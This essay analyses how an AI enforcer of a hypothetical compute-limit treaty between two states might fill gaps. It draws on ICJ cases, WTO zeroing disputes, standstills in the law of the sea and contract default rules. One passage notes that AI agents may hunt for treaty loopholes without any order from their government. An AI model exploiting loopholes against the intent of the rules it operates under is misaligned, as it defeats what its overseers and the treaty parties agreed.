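Read (1950) applied the purposive method in full in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Read*. He first surveyed the treaty with Hungary and found that the dispute clause was the guarantee for its substantive promises. He then reasoned that the majority's answer would deprive the treaty of a great part of its value, since a government accused of a violation could escape review just by breaking another promise. He found it "inconceivable" that the Allies would have agreed to such a procedure. Finally, he thought the opposite answer would not distort the text, because "third member" could mean a member additional to the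 parties' representatives and need not mean the last of three to arrive.

Like the majority, Read therefore accepted that a treaty's purpose cannot override its terms. They disagreed about whether the terms ruled out a reading based on purpose. The majority had the better reading of the appointment clause, whose steps follow an obvious order, but Read was right about the result, which was that the court had confirmed an obligation and left the other side with no way to get a commission to enforce it.

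### Implying a power and replacing a condition

A change of judges does not explain the different outcomes. All thirteen judges who sat in 1950 had also sat in 1949, and seven of them voted that the UN could claim on a victim's behalf but that the Secretary-General could not make the appointment.

One explanation is that the texts differed. The Charter had no provision on claims, so an implied power contradicted nothing in it. The peace treaties did provide for appointments, but only on a condition that was not met. On this explanation, A has a reasonable case, because no clause in its treaty with B excludes data generation from the count.

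The two decisions may also differ because different kinds of rule were missing. In 1949 the court gave an organisation a means of enforcing duties that states already owed it. In 1950, filling the gap would have given an official power over governments outside the case they had accepted, and the court said that such a clause "must be strictly construed". Counting data generation would make B's obligation heavier, so this dispute looks more like the 1950 case. Neither precedent fits A and B exactly, and a careful lawyer could argue for either.

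The 1949 reasoning would be more useful for gaps about the enforcer's own work. Suppose the treaty told the AI enforcer to verify each state's total but did not mention access to computing logs. The enforcer could make a good argument that it needs the logs to do this. But governments might not want a machine to infer its own powers, even when the inference is sound. They could require a human-run body to confirm each inferred power.

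### The World Trade Organization's rule against additions

The WTO tried to limit its adjudicators in writing. Article 3.2 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding requires them to clarify the trade agreements under the customary rules of interpretation, which include Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. It also provides that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in those agreements.

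The best-known dispute over this rule concerned zeroing, a method the United States used to calculate anti-dumping duties. A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than at home. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and sells one unit to the United States at $90 and another at $110. On average it has not dumped. With zeroing, the authorities count the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treat the $10 excess on the second as zero. The company then appears to have dumped by $10 on sales worth $200, a margin of 5%.

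The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, nevertheless ruled against the European version in 2001 and against American versions in a series of later cases. In a 2007 decision on a complaint by Japan, it rejected zeroing in several kinds of calculation and in later reviews of duties. It reasoned that an authority must find one margin for the product as a whole, and for one of the methods it could also cite the phrase "all comparable export transactions". The United States answered that negotiators had discussed a ban and failed to agree on one, so the Appellate Body had created an obligation that the members had not accepted. B would make a similar argument about data generation.

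Article 3.2 did not settle this, because the Appellate Body did not think it was adding anything. Judges who believe an obligation is already implicit in an agreement will say they have only found it. The United States also relied on a special clause that protects a national authority's reading if it is one of several permissible ones, but the Appellate Body held the American reading was not permissible. Zeroing became one of several grievances that led the United States to block new appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear appeals.

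A and B could copy the WTO's rule into their treaty. It would be somewhat useful as a warning, but it would not define where interpretation ends. WTO members could overrule the Appellate Body by adopting a binding interpretation with a three-quarters majority, though they never did this against the rulings on zeroing. In a treaty between two states, an override would need the consent of whichever state the enforcer had just favoured.

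### The case for looking to purpose

The main reason to accept these risks is that a bare list of prohibitions is easy to evade. B might split a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations into four runs of 0.75 × 10^26 each and merge the resulting models. If the drafters had only single runs in mind, the treaty might not cover this. B would obey every article while building the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. A would have restricted its own developers and got little in return, and a state that expects this will not sign.

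AI makes loopholes a bigger problem. *Treaty-Following AI* treats the exploitation of loopholes as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, and includes cases where agents exploit them without an order from their government. If B tells an agent to build the best possible model within the treaty, the agent has reason to look for gaps the drafters missed, and it can keep searching far longer than a ministry's lawyers. If the enforcer also considers the treaty's purpose, a loophole is worth less to B, because B cannot be sure that it will work.

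Defenders of the permissive default reply, with some justification, that the parties should write better treaties. The court noted in 1950 that a few treaties already provided for a party that refused to appoint a representative, and later drafters did the same. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets an outside official make the missing appointment. When China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines began in 2013 over the South China Sea, the official filled China's place and the case went ahead.

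Redrafting helps only future treaties, and it did nothing for the people the 1947 treaties were supposed to protect. The state that benefits from a loophole must agree to any amendment of an existing treaty. New methods of AI development may also appear faster than governments can negotiate. Filling gaps from a treaty's purpose is most attractive when one side uses an oversight to escape its obligations.

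### When purposes conflict

The method assumes that a treaty has a purpose clear enough to decide cases, but many treaties have several purposes. *Treaty-Following AI* lists a wide range of possible aims for AI agreements, from limiting rapid automated AI research to sharing the economic benefits of AI. A treaty with both aims might not specify whether a poorer member could use automated research to develop new medicines. The aim of limiting automated research would count against allowing this, while the aim of sharing benefits would count in favour.

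An interpreter can try to resolve this by moving to a more general purpose, such as making AI safe and useful. That purpose covers everything in the treaty but no longer favours either answer. A narrow purpose can decide the case, but then the answer depends mostly on which purpose the interpreter chose. Lawyers can narrow the choice by asking which purpose explains the particular article, as Read did with the dispute clause, and by disregarding aims that appear only in the preamble. Even then, more than one purpose may remain.

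### When the compromise is part of the purpose

A treaty also reflects how much each side was willing to give up for its aims. If A and B had wanted only to slow AI, they would have banned training altogether. They set the limit at 10^26 operations because B would not accept a lower one, or because both wanted room for their own companies. An enforcer that extends the limit to unmentioned cases whenever doing so would slow AI more ignores what the parties were unwilling to give up. The US Supreme Court made the same point about statutes in Rodriguez v. United States in 1987, when it wrote that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs".

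This is a serious objection to the bolder form of effectiveness, but a weaker one to the cautious form. Read claimed only that the dispute clause should not become worthless whenever one party found it inconvenient, not that it should protect human rights as much as possible. An interpreter can respect a compromise and still reject an answer that leaves one side with nothing.

For A and B, the enforcer would then check whether leaving generated data uncounted destroys most of the limit's value. If it does not, the enforcer should not fill the gap just because counting the data would be an improvement.

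### When the silence was deliberate

Deliberate silence is the hardest case for this method because the parties had no shared intention on the question. A wanted to count data generation, but B would not agree to a treaty that counted it. If the enforcer concludes from the treaty's purpose that both would have counted it, it contradicts the negotiating record.

In the South West Africa case, the International Court of Justice was sceptical of filling gaps even when they were oversights. Ethiopia and Liberia had complained about how South Africa administered what is now Namibia under a League of Nations mandate. They argued that judges should supply what the mandate's drafters would have provided had they foreseen the League's end. The court answered that it could not presume anyone's wishes about unforeseeable events. It did, however, check what the same states had done when they later replaced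 the mandates with UN trusteeships, and found that they had kept nearly the same structure. The judgment passed only on the president's casting vote, so it is weak authority for a general ban on such reasoning. But the check is a good one, and an enforcer could look at how A and B handled data generation in any later agreement.

A can reply that the two states agreed on more than B admits. They disagreed about data generation, but both accepted a limit that was meant to constrain training. If developers turn out to be able to replace almost all training with data generation, B cannot plausibly claim that it agreed to a meaningless treaty. This reply is fair in extreme cases, but where the limit keeps much of its value, B can answer that A knew about the risk and accepted it.

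A might add that the silence covered only the question as the negotiators understood it. If data generation used 1% of a developer's computing when they met, and now uses five times as much as training, A could argue that they left only a small matter open. The argument is plausible, but it depends on evidence of what the delegations expected. It would fail if B had refused because it planned to generate data on this scale.

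The best reply is that A and B may have consented to the method. Two states that cannot agree on an answer can still agree on who will give it, and if they knowingly choose an enforcer that fills gaps from the treaty's purpose, they have in that sense consented to its answer. But they have to make that choice explicitly. States that sign under the ordinary rules of interpretation have no reason to expect gaps to be filled this way, given how often judges have refused to do it. Without an explicit choice, the enforcer needs another rule for deliberate silences. One option is to decline to decide, but whether a tribunal may do so has long been debated.

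### What an AI enforcer would need

To fill gaps from the treaty's purpose, an AI enforcer would need to know what that purpose is. If A and B leave it to infer one from the preamble, its developers will decide how much weight each phrase gets. The parties would do better to state a purpose for each important article and rank the purposes where they conflict. Agreeing on these purposes is difficult for the same reason that the gap exists. A delegation that sees how a purpose would decide the question of data generation will resist it, and a clever delegation may propose a purpose that looks harmless but is worded to settle that question in its favor.

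The system would also need the right legal materials, including a current record of which other treaties bind both states and with what reservations. To identify general principles, it would need national laws from every region. A model trained on far more American and European law than African or Asian law could treat a Western doctrine as universal. The commission's requirement of a "wide and representative" comparison therefore applies to the enforcer's data as well as its reasoning.

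The facts are probably a greater difficulty than the law. An argument from purpose depends on what would happen under each answer the enforcer could choose. To determine whether free data generation would defeat the limit, the enforcer has to know how much generated data improves a model, and that will change as methods improve. Much of the evidence is in B's laboratories, and B has a reason to withhold it. A court can hear experts from both sides and take a year to decide, but an agent that checks orders all day can't, so the parties would need to settle the factual assumptions in advance and update them regularly.

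Finally, the enforcer would need to know when to stop. Read's approach can be turned into a procedure:

1. Reject any answer that contradicts the treaty's terms.
2. Ask whether leaving the gap open would deprive the provision of a great part of its value.
3. If it would, supply the narrowest rule that prevents this.
4. If it would not, report that the treaty has no rule on the matter.

The third step goes further than Read, who was choosing between two readings of a clause. "A great part" is also vague, and a machine needs something closer to a number to apply it consistently, such as half of the slowdown the parties expected from the limit. Whatever the number, the enforcer should report that it has filled a gap and which purpose it used. Otherwise A and B could not tell which rules they wrote and which the enforcer supplied, and would not know what to overrule.

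### Two purposes and two verdicts

Suppose the preamble of the treaty between A and B states the treaty's aims in one sentence that both delegations could easily agree to. The parties wish "to slow the development of dangerous AI capabilities through limits that each can verify, while preserving beneficial uses of AI".

One enforcer takes the treaty's purpose to be slowing dangerous capabilities. Generated data can make a model more capable, so if the operations used to generate it didn't count, B could keep improving its models by using more compute to generate data. The enforcer therefore counts them. B has used 4 × 10^26 operations on data and 0.8 × 10^26 on training, and the total of 4.8 × 10^26 puts it in breach by a wide margin.

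Another enforcer takes the treaty's purpose to be setting a verifiable limit while leaving other uses of AI alone. A model that writes training data runs much like one that answers customers' questions, so to count only the first, inspectors would have to read what the model writes and trace where it goes. Because that would expose ordinary commercial use to the other state, this enforcer counts only training and finds that B, at 80% of the limit, has complied.

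Neither enforcer has misread the sentence. The verdict depends on which part of it they treat as the main aim, and A and B never decided that. The first enforcer also has a problem of its own, because it has assumed that an operation spent on data does as much for capability as an operation spent on training. Slowing capabilities doesn't require that assumption. A more careful enforcer would count each operation spent on data as some fraction *w* of a training operation, and B would be in breach if

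0.8 + 4*w* > 1, which means *w* > 0.05.

On this view, B complies if an operation spent on data is worth at most 5% of one spent on training, and violates the treaty if it is worth more. This rule is arguably the most faithful to the treaty's purpose of slowing capabilities, but neither delegation proposed it. They argued only about whether data generation counts. B could not know whether it was complying without an estimate of *w*, and a lawful plan could become a breach partway through the run if the quality of the generated data improved.

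## Declining to decide and preserving the status quo

If an enforcer neither permits B's data generation nor writes a rule about it, it can decline to decide, as Siorat thought a court must when states intended the silence. It can instead apply a standstill, which bars any party from changing the situation irreversibly while the question remains open. Both options leave the answer to A and B, but they affect what B's machines do in the meantime very differently.

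### Lauterpacht and Stone

Roman jurors could vote *non liquet* ("it is not clear") instead of convicting or acquitting. Many modern legal systems have removed the option. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent or obscure risks prosecution for denial of justice. The Institut de Droit International, a learned society, proposed a similar prohibition for international arbitrators in 1875.

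In the late 1950s Hersch Lauterpacht, then a judge of the ICJ, and the legal philosopher Julius Stone argued over whether international law already contained such a prohibition. Lauterpacht thought it did. Scobbie's *The Theorist as Judge* traces this to Lauterpacht's view that law exists to secure order, and fails if a disputed rule can stay in dispute forever. Lauterpacht accepted that treaties and custom have gaps, but held that a court can always derive an answer from general principles of law, which the ICJ's statute tells it to apply. Like Kelsen, he argued that a lawsuit always has a result, because a claimant who cannot show a rule loses. He also thought that states that submit a dispute to a court cannot then complain that no law covers it.

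Stone agreed that tribunals had practically never pronounced a non liquet, but he didn't think this proved they were forbidden to. His main objection was that general principles rarely point to one answer. A judge who must always answer has to choose which principle to extend, which Stone called a law-creating choice. National judges make such choices too, but a parliament can correct them, while no international legislature can do so without the consent of the states concerned. The argument from lawsuits also fails for advisory opinions, which have no claimant or respondent.

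Quane mostly sides with Stone, concluding that courts have discretion to declare a non liquet and that any prohibition on doing so is doubtful. This seems right for deliberate silences. Lauterpacht's point about consent is strong when two governments take a dispute to court because they want it settled, but A and B have not asked their enforcer to complete the treaty.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

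The ICJ came closest to a non liquet when the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In its advisory opinion, the ICJ (1996) found neither a specific authorisation nor a comprehensive ban. It held that using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. However, it could not conclude whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

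The court gave reasons for declining to decide. States that defended the limited use of small weapons had not specified when such use would be justified, or whether it would escalate. But the court lacked enough evidence to conclude that every conceivable use would break the law. It added that it could not ignore a state's right to survival, or the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for decades.

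The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, which passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. The ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) lists the judges on each side, but the two sides do not correspond to views for and against legality. Judges Koroma and Weeramantry voted no because they thought the weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Judge Guillaume also voted no, although he thought a state could use them as the last means of ensuring its survival. Judge Oda thought the Court should have given no opinion.

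Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected to the court's refusal to decide. She wrote that non liquet was "no part of the Court's jurisprudence", since the court had previously declined to answer only for reasons of propriety or procedure. She argued that if the right of self-defence and humanitarian law conflict, a judge must decide which prevails and explain why. She also noted that by not deciding the case of extreme self-defence, the court left open the possibility that a use of nuclear weapons contrary to humanitarian law might still be lawful, which was more than the nuclear powers themselves had claimed.

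The judges disagreed about what the court had done. Guillaume reasoned that states remain free to act where the law is silent, so the court had implicitly permitted the use of nuclear weapons in that extreme case. Bedjaoui rejected this. In a passage that *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization* quotes, he wrote that the Lotus judgment had given a green light, whereas the present court "does not feel able to give a signal either way". According to the United Nations' summary of the other opinions, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Judge Vereshchetin thought that a court giving advice should report a gap and leave it unfilled. Koroma feared that states inclined to use the weapons would now judge for themselves whether doing so was lawful.

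Scholars disagree about whether the paragraph was a non liquet. Morita (2017), in *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited*, argues that it was, but that the court lacked facts rather than law. Humanitarian law and the right of self-defence both applied, but in Morita's view the judges could not rank them without a concrete case showing how harmful and how necessary the weapons were. This argument is only partly convincing, because the court mentioned both the facts at its disposal and the current state of international law. A judge also could not decide from evidence about blast and fallout alone whether a state's survival outweighs the protection of civilians.

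Still, Morita's distinction is useful for an AI enforcer. If B has withheld its computing logs, the enforcer lacks a fact that B can supply. If the treaty has no rule on data generation, the logs won't help, and only A and B can add the rule. An enforcer that reports both situations as "unable to determine compliance" leaves A unsure whether to demand documents or open negotiations.

### Abstention by a machine

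Stone saw that a non liquet and a rule that silence means permission may have the same practical effect, because under either one the court does not decide against the defendant. Morita reports that Gerald Fitzmaurice, an ICJ judge, similarly thought that a tribunal that rejects a claim because no rule covers the case has in substance declared a non liquet.

When enforcement is automatic, declining to decide has nearly the same effect as a permissive default. Suppose the treaty between A and B requires the enforcer to suspend B's imports of AI chips if B exceeds the limit, but doesn't settle whether generating data counts toward the limit. If the enforcer abstains on that question, it suspends nothing, so the chips keep arriving and B keeps generating data. A system built on the permissive default would take the same actions in the same order, and only its report would differ.

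The sentence has some value because A keeps its legal claim, but B will have its model by the time A can press that claim. Leaving a question unanswered does more harm to the side that needs something to change. Morita describes a dispute over dams on the Danube as a non liquet in practice, because in 1997 the ICJ left Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate a solution and they never reached one. Czechoslovakia had already diverted the river to a power station in 1992, and the station kept running even though the court held that the diversion was unlawful.

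Abstention can also work as a prohibition if the enforcer must approve a job before it starts. The effect of "no decision" therefore depends on whether the system is built to release jobs or to interrupt them. A will want a system that releases jobs and B will want one that interrupts them, so their dispute over data generation will continue as a dispute over system architecture. They will face the same choice if the question is referred to a human body.

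### A standstill at sea

A standstill is meant to limit the damage from whatever happens before a decision is reached. The law of the sea has the best-developed version, because neighbouring coastal states often claim the same stretch of seabed and can take decades to agree on a boundary. Articles 74 and 83 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea give them two duties while they wait, neither of which settles who owns the seabed. They must make every effort to agree on practical provisional arrangements and must not "jeopardize or hamper the reaching of the final agreement".

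In September 2007, an arbitral tribunal worked out what this means in Guyana v Suriname. Guyana had licensed a Canadian company, CGX, to explore for oil in waters that Suriname also claimed. In June 2000, Surinamese patrol boats approached CGX's drilling rig at night and ordered it to leave within twelve hours or face the consequences, and the rig left.

The tribunal held that a state may not act alone in a disputed area if the activity causes permanent physical change. This rules out exploratory drilling, which alters the seabed, but allows seismic surveys, in which a ship sends sound waves into the seabed and records the echoes. The ICJ had reasoned similarly in 1976, when it refused to stop a Turkish survey ship in waters that Greece claimed. The tribunal did not want to prohibit all activity in disputed waters, because boundary disputes are slow and coastal states need to develop their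 economies.

The tribunal found that both sides had broken the rule, Guyana by allowing the drilling and Suriname by threatening force. The tribunal's boundary gave Guyana most of the disputed area, but that did not excuse the drilling. A standstill differs from a preliminary guess about who will win, because a party can breach it even if it is right about the underlying question. The tribunal also listed what Guyana could have done instead, such as giving Suriname formal notice, inviting it to observe, and offering to share the results.

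The physical test is attractive for a machine because it is easy to check, but it is incomplete. In 2015, in a dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana not to start new drilling in the disputed area. It also ordered Ghana to prevent anyone from using confidential information from its exploration to Côte d'Ivoire's disadvantage. The chamber recognised that a survey can change the parties' positions without altering the seabed, because one party learns where the oil is.

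### Orders that hold the position

Where a treaty has no standstill clause, a court can impose something similar through provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. For decades lawyers disagreed about whether the ICJ's provisional measures were binding, because Article 41 of its statute describes them only as measures that the court may "indicate" and that "ought to be taken".

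The LaGrand case settled whether the ICJ's interim orders are binding. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during a bank robbery, and the authorities had not told them of their right to contact the German consulate. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany went to the ICJ on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed, and the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until it had ruled. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and Arizona executed Walter on 3 March.

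In June 2001 the ICJ held that the order had been binding and that the United States had breached it. The English and French versions of Article 41 differ in force, so the court looked to the purpose of the statute. The court exists to settle disputes by binding decisions, and it could not do so if a party were free to destroy the subject of a dispute first. This purposive reasoning is modest because it protects the court's ability to decide the dispute without affecting which side wins.

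Provisional measures from the ICJ are harder to obtain than a standstill under the law of the sea. The court requires urgency and a risk of irreparable harm, and in recent years it has also asked whether the rights claimed are plausible. An enforcer that applies a standstill automatically would need some version of the plausibility test. Otherwise A could halt any project in B's data centres by asserting that the treaty has a gap.

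### What waiting costs

A standstill binds both parties equally, but it preserves any lead one of them already has. This matters less in seabed disputes, because the oil stays where it is and a state that waits ten years for a boundary can still pump it. A lead in AI doesn't hold its value in the same way. If A trained a model on generated data before anyone raised the question, the standstill lets A keep using that model but stops B from building an equivalent.

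The choice of starting point makes this worse. In the Ghana case, the chamber let drilling already under way continue, because stopping would have been expensive and abandoned equipment could have polluted the sea. That was sensible for those wells, but it also rewarded the state that had drilled first. A rule for A and B that exempted work in progress would likewise reward whichever started first, while a rule without the exemption could ruin a run that B had begun in good faith.

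Not acting can also cause harm, as the Ghana order acknowledged. Suppose B wants the data for a model that would help its hospitals contain an epidemic. If the enforcer makes B wait six months, the deaths in those months are as irreversible as any drilling into the seabed. Or suppose the treaty expires after three years. A two-year standstill would then use up most of whatever freedom B had. Nobody can give back lost time, so if "irreversible" meant only "impossible to undo", a standstill would forbid waiting as well as acting. The enforcer has to ask the narrower question of which party's loss the other could later make good, by payment, deletion or extra time.

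A standstill also needs an end date. If it lasts until A and B agree, and A is content for data generation to stop, A has no reason to agree to anything. But when the standstill ends, the treaty still has no rule for the enforcer to apply, so the enforcer needs another default.

### B's data under each rule

If the enforcer abstains, it reports that the treaty has no rule on whether to count B's 4 × 10^26 operations of data generation together with B's 0.8 × 10^26 operations of training. B then completes its model, as it would under the permissive default.

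A standstill takes more work. The enforcer should first set aside whatever is lawful on both readings. If B spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on training, it can spend another 0.2 × 10^26 on data and stay within the limit even if both count. Only the remaining 3.8 × 10^26 is in dispute.

The enforcer must then find the irreversible step. Generating the data is more like a seismic survey than drilling, because it produces files that B can lock away or delete, and A has lost little as long as nobody trains on them. Training is closer to drilling, because what a model learns is spread through its parameters and is hard to remove. B could delete the whole model, but A would have trouble verifying that no copy survived. A narrow standstill would therefore let B generate all the data, seal the disputed part so that neither state can open it alone, and train only on the rest. The parties would have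 to agree that sealed data does not count towards the limit, since otherwise B might breach the treaty by following the standstill.

If A and B later decide that data generation counts, B deletes the sealed files and has wasted a lot of computing. If they decide that it doesn't, B unseals the files and trains its model late. B will point out that it bears the burden either way, but the burden is much smaller than under a ban.

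The seal is the weak point because files, unlike oil wells, are easy to copy. B's engineers will also learn something about generating good data even if they never use this batch. If A cannot verify that B has kept no copy, the enforcer has to stop B earlier, at 0.2 × 10^26 operations, when B has generated 5% of the data it planned. While that stop lasts, A has the limit it failed to get in the negotiations.

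## Default rules borrowed from contract law

When a standstill ends and A and B still disagree, the enforcer needs another rule for the gap. Judges face the same problem with private contracts, and contract scholars have developed three kinds of default rule for it. A majoritarian default supplies the term that most parties in the same position would have agreed on. A penalty default works against the party best able to raise the issue, which gives that party a reason to state its terms. A pro-defendant default lets either party enforce the incomplete deal, but only with the missing terms filled in the way most favourable to the other side.

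### What most parties would have agreed

Courts traditionally refused to enforce a contract with an important gap. In 1916, New York's highest court threw out a promise to pay an employee "a fair share" of the profits, because nobody could tell what fraction that meant. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every American state later adopted, judges instead fill most gaps with reasonable terms. If the parties leave out the date of payment, for example, the buyer must pay on receiving the goods.

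The usual argument for having the law supply the term that most companies would choose is that it saves drafting costs. Most companies can stay silent, and the rest can write something else. A judge who can work out what the two parties would have chosen should use that term. Otherwise, the judge uses the typical one.

Typical terms are hard to find. *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) says that centuries of common law produced few defaults, because a rule that courts apply to everyone has to suit parties in very different trades. The rule on market damages has lasted because a judge needs only the contract price and the market price to apply it. *Democratic Defaults* (Stone, 2026) adds that the more parties differ, the more a lawmaker must know about what they want and what it costs them to avoid a rule they dislike.

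### Making the informed party speak

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in a 1989 article, *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that some gaps exist because one party gains by withholding information from the other. A court that fills such a gap with a typical term rewards that party for withholding it.

The standard example is Hadley v Baxendale, an 1854 English case. A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft for replacement. The court held that the carrier did not owe the mill's lost profits because it could not have foreseen them. A mill owner who expects unusually large losses from a delay therefore has a reason to warn the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more. Under a rule of full compensation, the owner would do better to say nothing and pay the ordinary price.

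The default works only if the informed party knows about it and expects to lose less by speaking up than by accepting the bad term. Both assumptions are reasonable for a company with a lawyer, but less obviously so for a state.

### The lease with no rent

Ben-Shahar (2004) argues in *'Agreeing to Disagree'* that neither family suits a gap that the parties left on purpose. He imagines a landlord and a tenant who agree on everything except the rent, where a reasonable rent is anywhere from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A majoritarian court might set it at $4,000. A court using a penalty default might rule against whoever drafted the lease, which would make the rent $3,000 if the landlord drafted it.

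Ben-Shahar objects that because both courts set a single figure, the parties cannot leave the rent open. If the landlord can foresee that silence means $4,000, signing a lease with no rent amounts to agreeing to $4,000. But the landlord may have wanted to bind the tenant to everything else while keeping a veto over the rent. Refusing to enforce the lease is no better, because either side could then abandon the terms they did settle.

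Under his pro-defendant default, the rent depends on which party seeks to enforce the lease. The tenant can enforce it only at $5,000, the most the landlord could reasonably have hoped for, and the landlord can enforce it only at $3,000. The incomplete lease becomes two complete ones. Each party may enforce only the one that favours the other, and if neither wants to, there is no lease.

The argument for this is about consent. The landlord can fairly refuse $4,000, because he kept a veto in the hope of getting more, but he has no good reason to refuse $5,000, the deal he was after. Ben-Shahar admits that the landlord's consent to $5,000 is still a fiction, but less of one than the claim that both parties would have agreed on $4,000. The argument is good where only rent matters. A landlord might also want to remove a tenant who disturbs the neighbours, and then even the highest rent would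 not satisfy him. Ben-Shahar concedes this and thinks it may partly explain why judges seldom use the rule.

Some courts have filled gaps in a contract with terms that favor the party resisting enforcement. An Iowa lease allowed renewal at a rent to be agreed between $47.50 and $77.50, and in 1952 the state's supreme court let the tenant renew at the maximum. In a California case, a landowner sold 16 acres of a 450-acre property for $50,000 without settling which acres, then backed out. The court told the buyer to accept any suitable parcel the seller chose, but let the buyer choose if the seller refused. This gave the seller a reason to reveal which parcel it would least mind losing.

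### The three rules and B's data

Each rule treats the silence about data generation differently. Under a majoritarian default, the enforcer would ask whether most states that limit training would count the computing used to generate data. A could cite the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on the developers of very large models and counts synthetic data generation towards its threshold of 10^25 operations. B would answer that a legislature imposed that definition on companies, so it is poor evidence of what two rival states would accept in a bargain. B has the stronger argument, and a single law would not show what is typical.

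A penalty default would probably work against B, which knows how much data it plans to generate and how much the data improves its models. Data would count unless the treaty excluded it, so B would be at 4.8 × 10^26 operations and in breach. If B had known the rule in advance, it would have had to ask for an exclusion, and A could have learned something about B's plans. But the two delegations had already discussed the question without agreeing, so the penalty would mostly give A what it failed to win in the negotiations.

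Under the pro-defendant default, the enforcer fills the gap with the term B wanted, because A is the party seeking enforcement. Data doesn't count, so B is at 80% of the limit, as under the permissive default. The two rules will usually give the same result when the dispute is over how far a prohibition extends, because the accused state wants the narrower version.

They remain different rules, though. Like the lease, the treaty turns into two versions. A can hold B to a limit under which data counts for neither state, while B can hold A to a limit under which data counts for both, because A proposed that and cannot reasonably reject it. B has no use for this option while B is the one generating data, but might want it if A later built more data centres. Under the permissive default, B would need A's agreement to tighten the limit.

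### A promised share of computing time

The rules give different results when a treaty requires a state to provide something but doesn't say how much. Suppose A and B sign a second treaty, about a computing cluster in A that supplies a million GPU-hours a month. A promises B a share of the computing time, and in return B admits A's inspectors to its data centres. During the talks A would not offer more than 5% and B would not accept less than 15%, so they wrote that they would agree on the share later. They never do, and A gives B nothing.

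An enforcer with the permissive default looks for a rule that A has broken. It finds no rule requiring a particular amount, so B gets nothing. B could object that "a share" must be more than zero, but on that reading a single GPU-hour would satisfy the treaty.

A majoritarian enforcer might settle on 10%, or 100,000 GPU-hours. This figure is a guess halfway between two demands, and it would make A give twice the share it was willing to give, even though it looks fair.

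Under the pro-defendant default, B can enforce the promise at 5% and receive 50,000 GPU-hours. A cannot complain, because 5% was its own offer. If B had instead shut out the inspectors, arguing that the share was never agreed, A could insist on the inspections only by supplying 15%, or 150,000 GPU-hours.

This seems the best of the three answers. It gives the promise some content without making either state accept a compromise it had rejected. It also lets B spend money on network links and trained staff, knowing that A can't withdraw its offer once the money is spent. Ben-Shahar thinks parties invest more, and finish more of their negotiations, when each knows the other cannot simply leave.

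One worry is that A would never offer more than 5% under the rule. Ben-Shahar replies that A would be just as tempted to bargain stubbornly without it. B could always have accepted 5% while A was offering it, so the rule matters only if A would rather give nothing. He is right, but this also means the rule will not help B get from 5% to 10%.

Resentment is another drawback. In *Behavioral International Law and Economics* (2014), van Aaken reports a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A party who gets less than that still does what the contract literally requires but stops cooperating beyond it. If B had hoped for 15% and receives 5%, it may still admit A's inspectors but make them wait at every door. Experiments on people support the theory, though van Aaken warns against assuming that states behave the same way. Still,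 the risk seems real for a treaty that depends on inspections.

### Too few treaties to compare

In one respect, the pro-defendant default suits treaties better than contracts. American courts usually refuse to enforce an "agreement to agree", but states can make binding ones, as Ben-Shahar notes. Treaty negotiators also settle a text article by article and consider it improper to reopen an article that both sides have accepted. Ben-Shahar's rule protects this partial progress.

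The majoritarian default transfers less well to treaties. A judge who needs a reasonable rent can look at thousands of leases, but an enforcer looking for the usual share of a computing cluster may find no comparable treaty. Investment law is an exception, since *Last Year's Model?* counts more than 3,000 agreements that protect foreign investors. Even there, a term may be common because many states made the same mistake. *When the claim hits* (Poulsen and Aisbett, 2013) found that developing countries often ignored the risks of investment treaties until an investor brought a claim against them. An enforcer that copied the usual terms into a new treaty would treat that inattention as agreement.

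Arbel and Hoffman suggest inferring a contract's missing term from the rest of its text. Doing the same for a treaty would reduce the need for comparable deals, but A and B never had a shared term to infer.

Stone instead defends majoritarian defaults because a typical term gives the parties a neutral starting point for working out what would be fair between them. In her view, the term need not match what they would have agreed, and the court imposes it only if their talks fail. For A and B, 10% might be such a starting point even though neither wanted it. But Stone's account requires parties who negotiate in good faith about what is just, and a state that expects the enforcer to impose 10% has little reason to discuss anything worse for itself.

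The pro-defendant default depends least on comparisons with similar treaties, because A's offer of 5% is in the negotiating record. If A had never named a figure, the enforcer would have to estimate the lowest reasonable share, and the lack of similar treaties would matter again. The enforcer could use the Californian court's method and ask A to name a share, telling A that B may choose if A refuses. Someone would still have to judge whether an answer of 0.1% counts as a refusal.

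### Whether states would speak up

Penalty defaults seem well suited to treaties because states hide a great deal from each other. Van Aaken describes private information as the biggest problem that uncertainty creates for treaty design. However, it is unclear whether an unfavorable default would induce states to reveal anything.

Evidence that defaults affect states' choices comes from treaty clauses that let states accept or refuse the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, argues that the way a treaty frames this choice has a powerful effect that rational self-interest does not explain. According to Hyvarinen's summary in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, 80% of states kept the court's jurisdiction when they had to opt out to avoid it, but only a small percentage accepted it when they had to opt in. Under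 the UN climate convention, the Netherlands was the only state to opt in.

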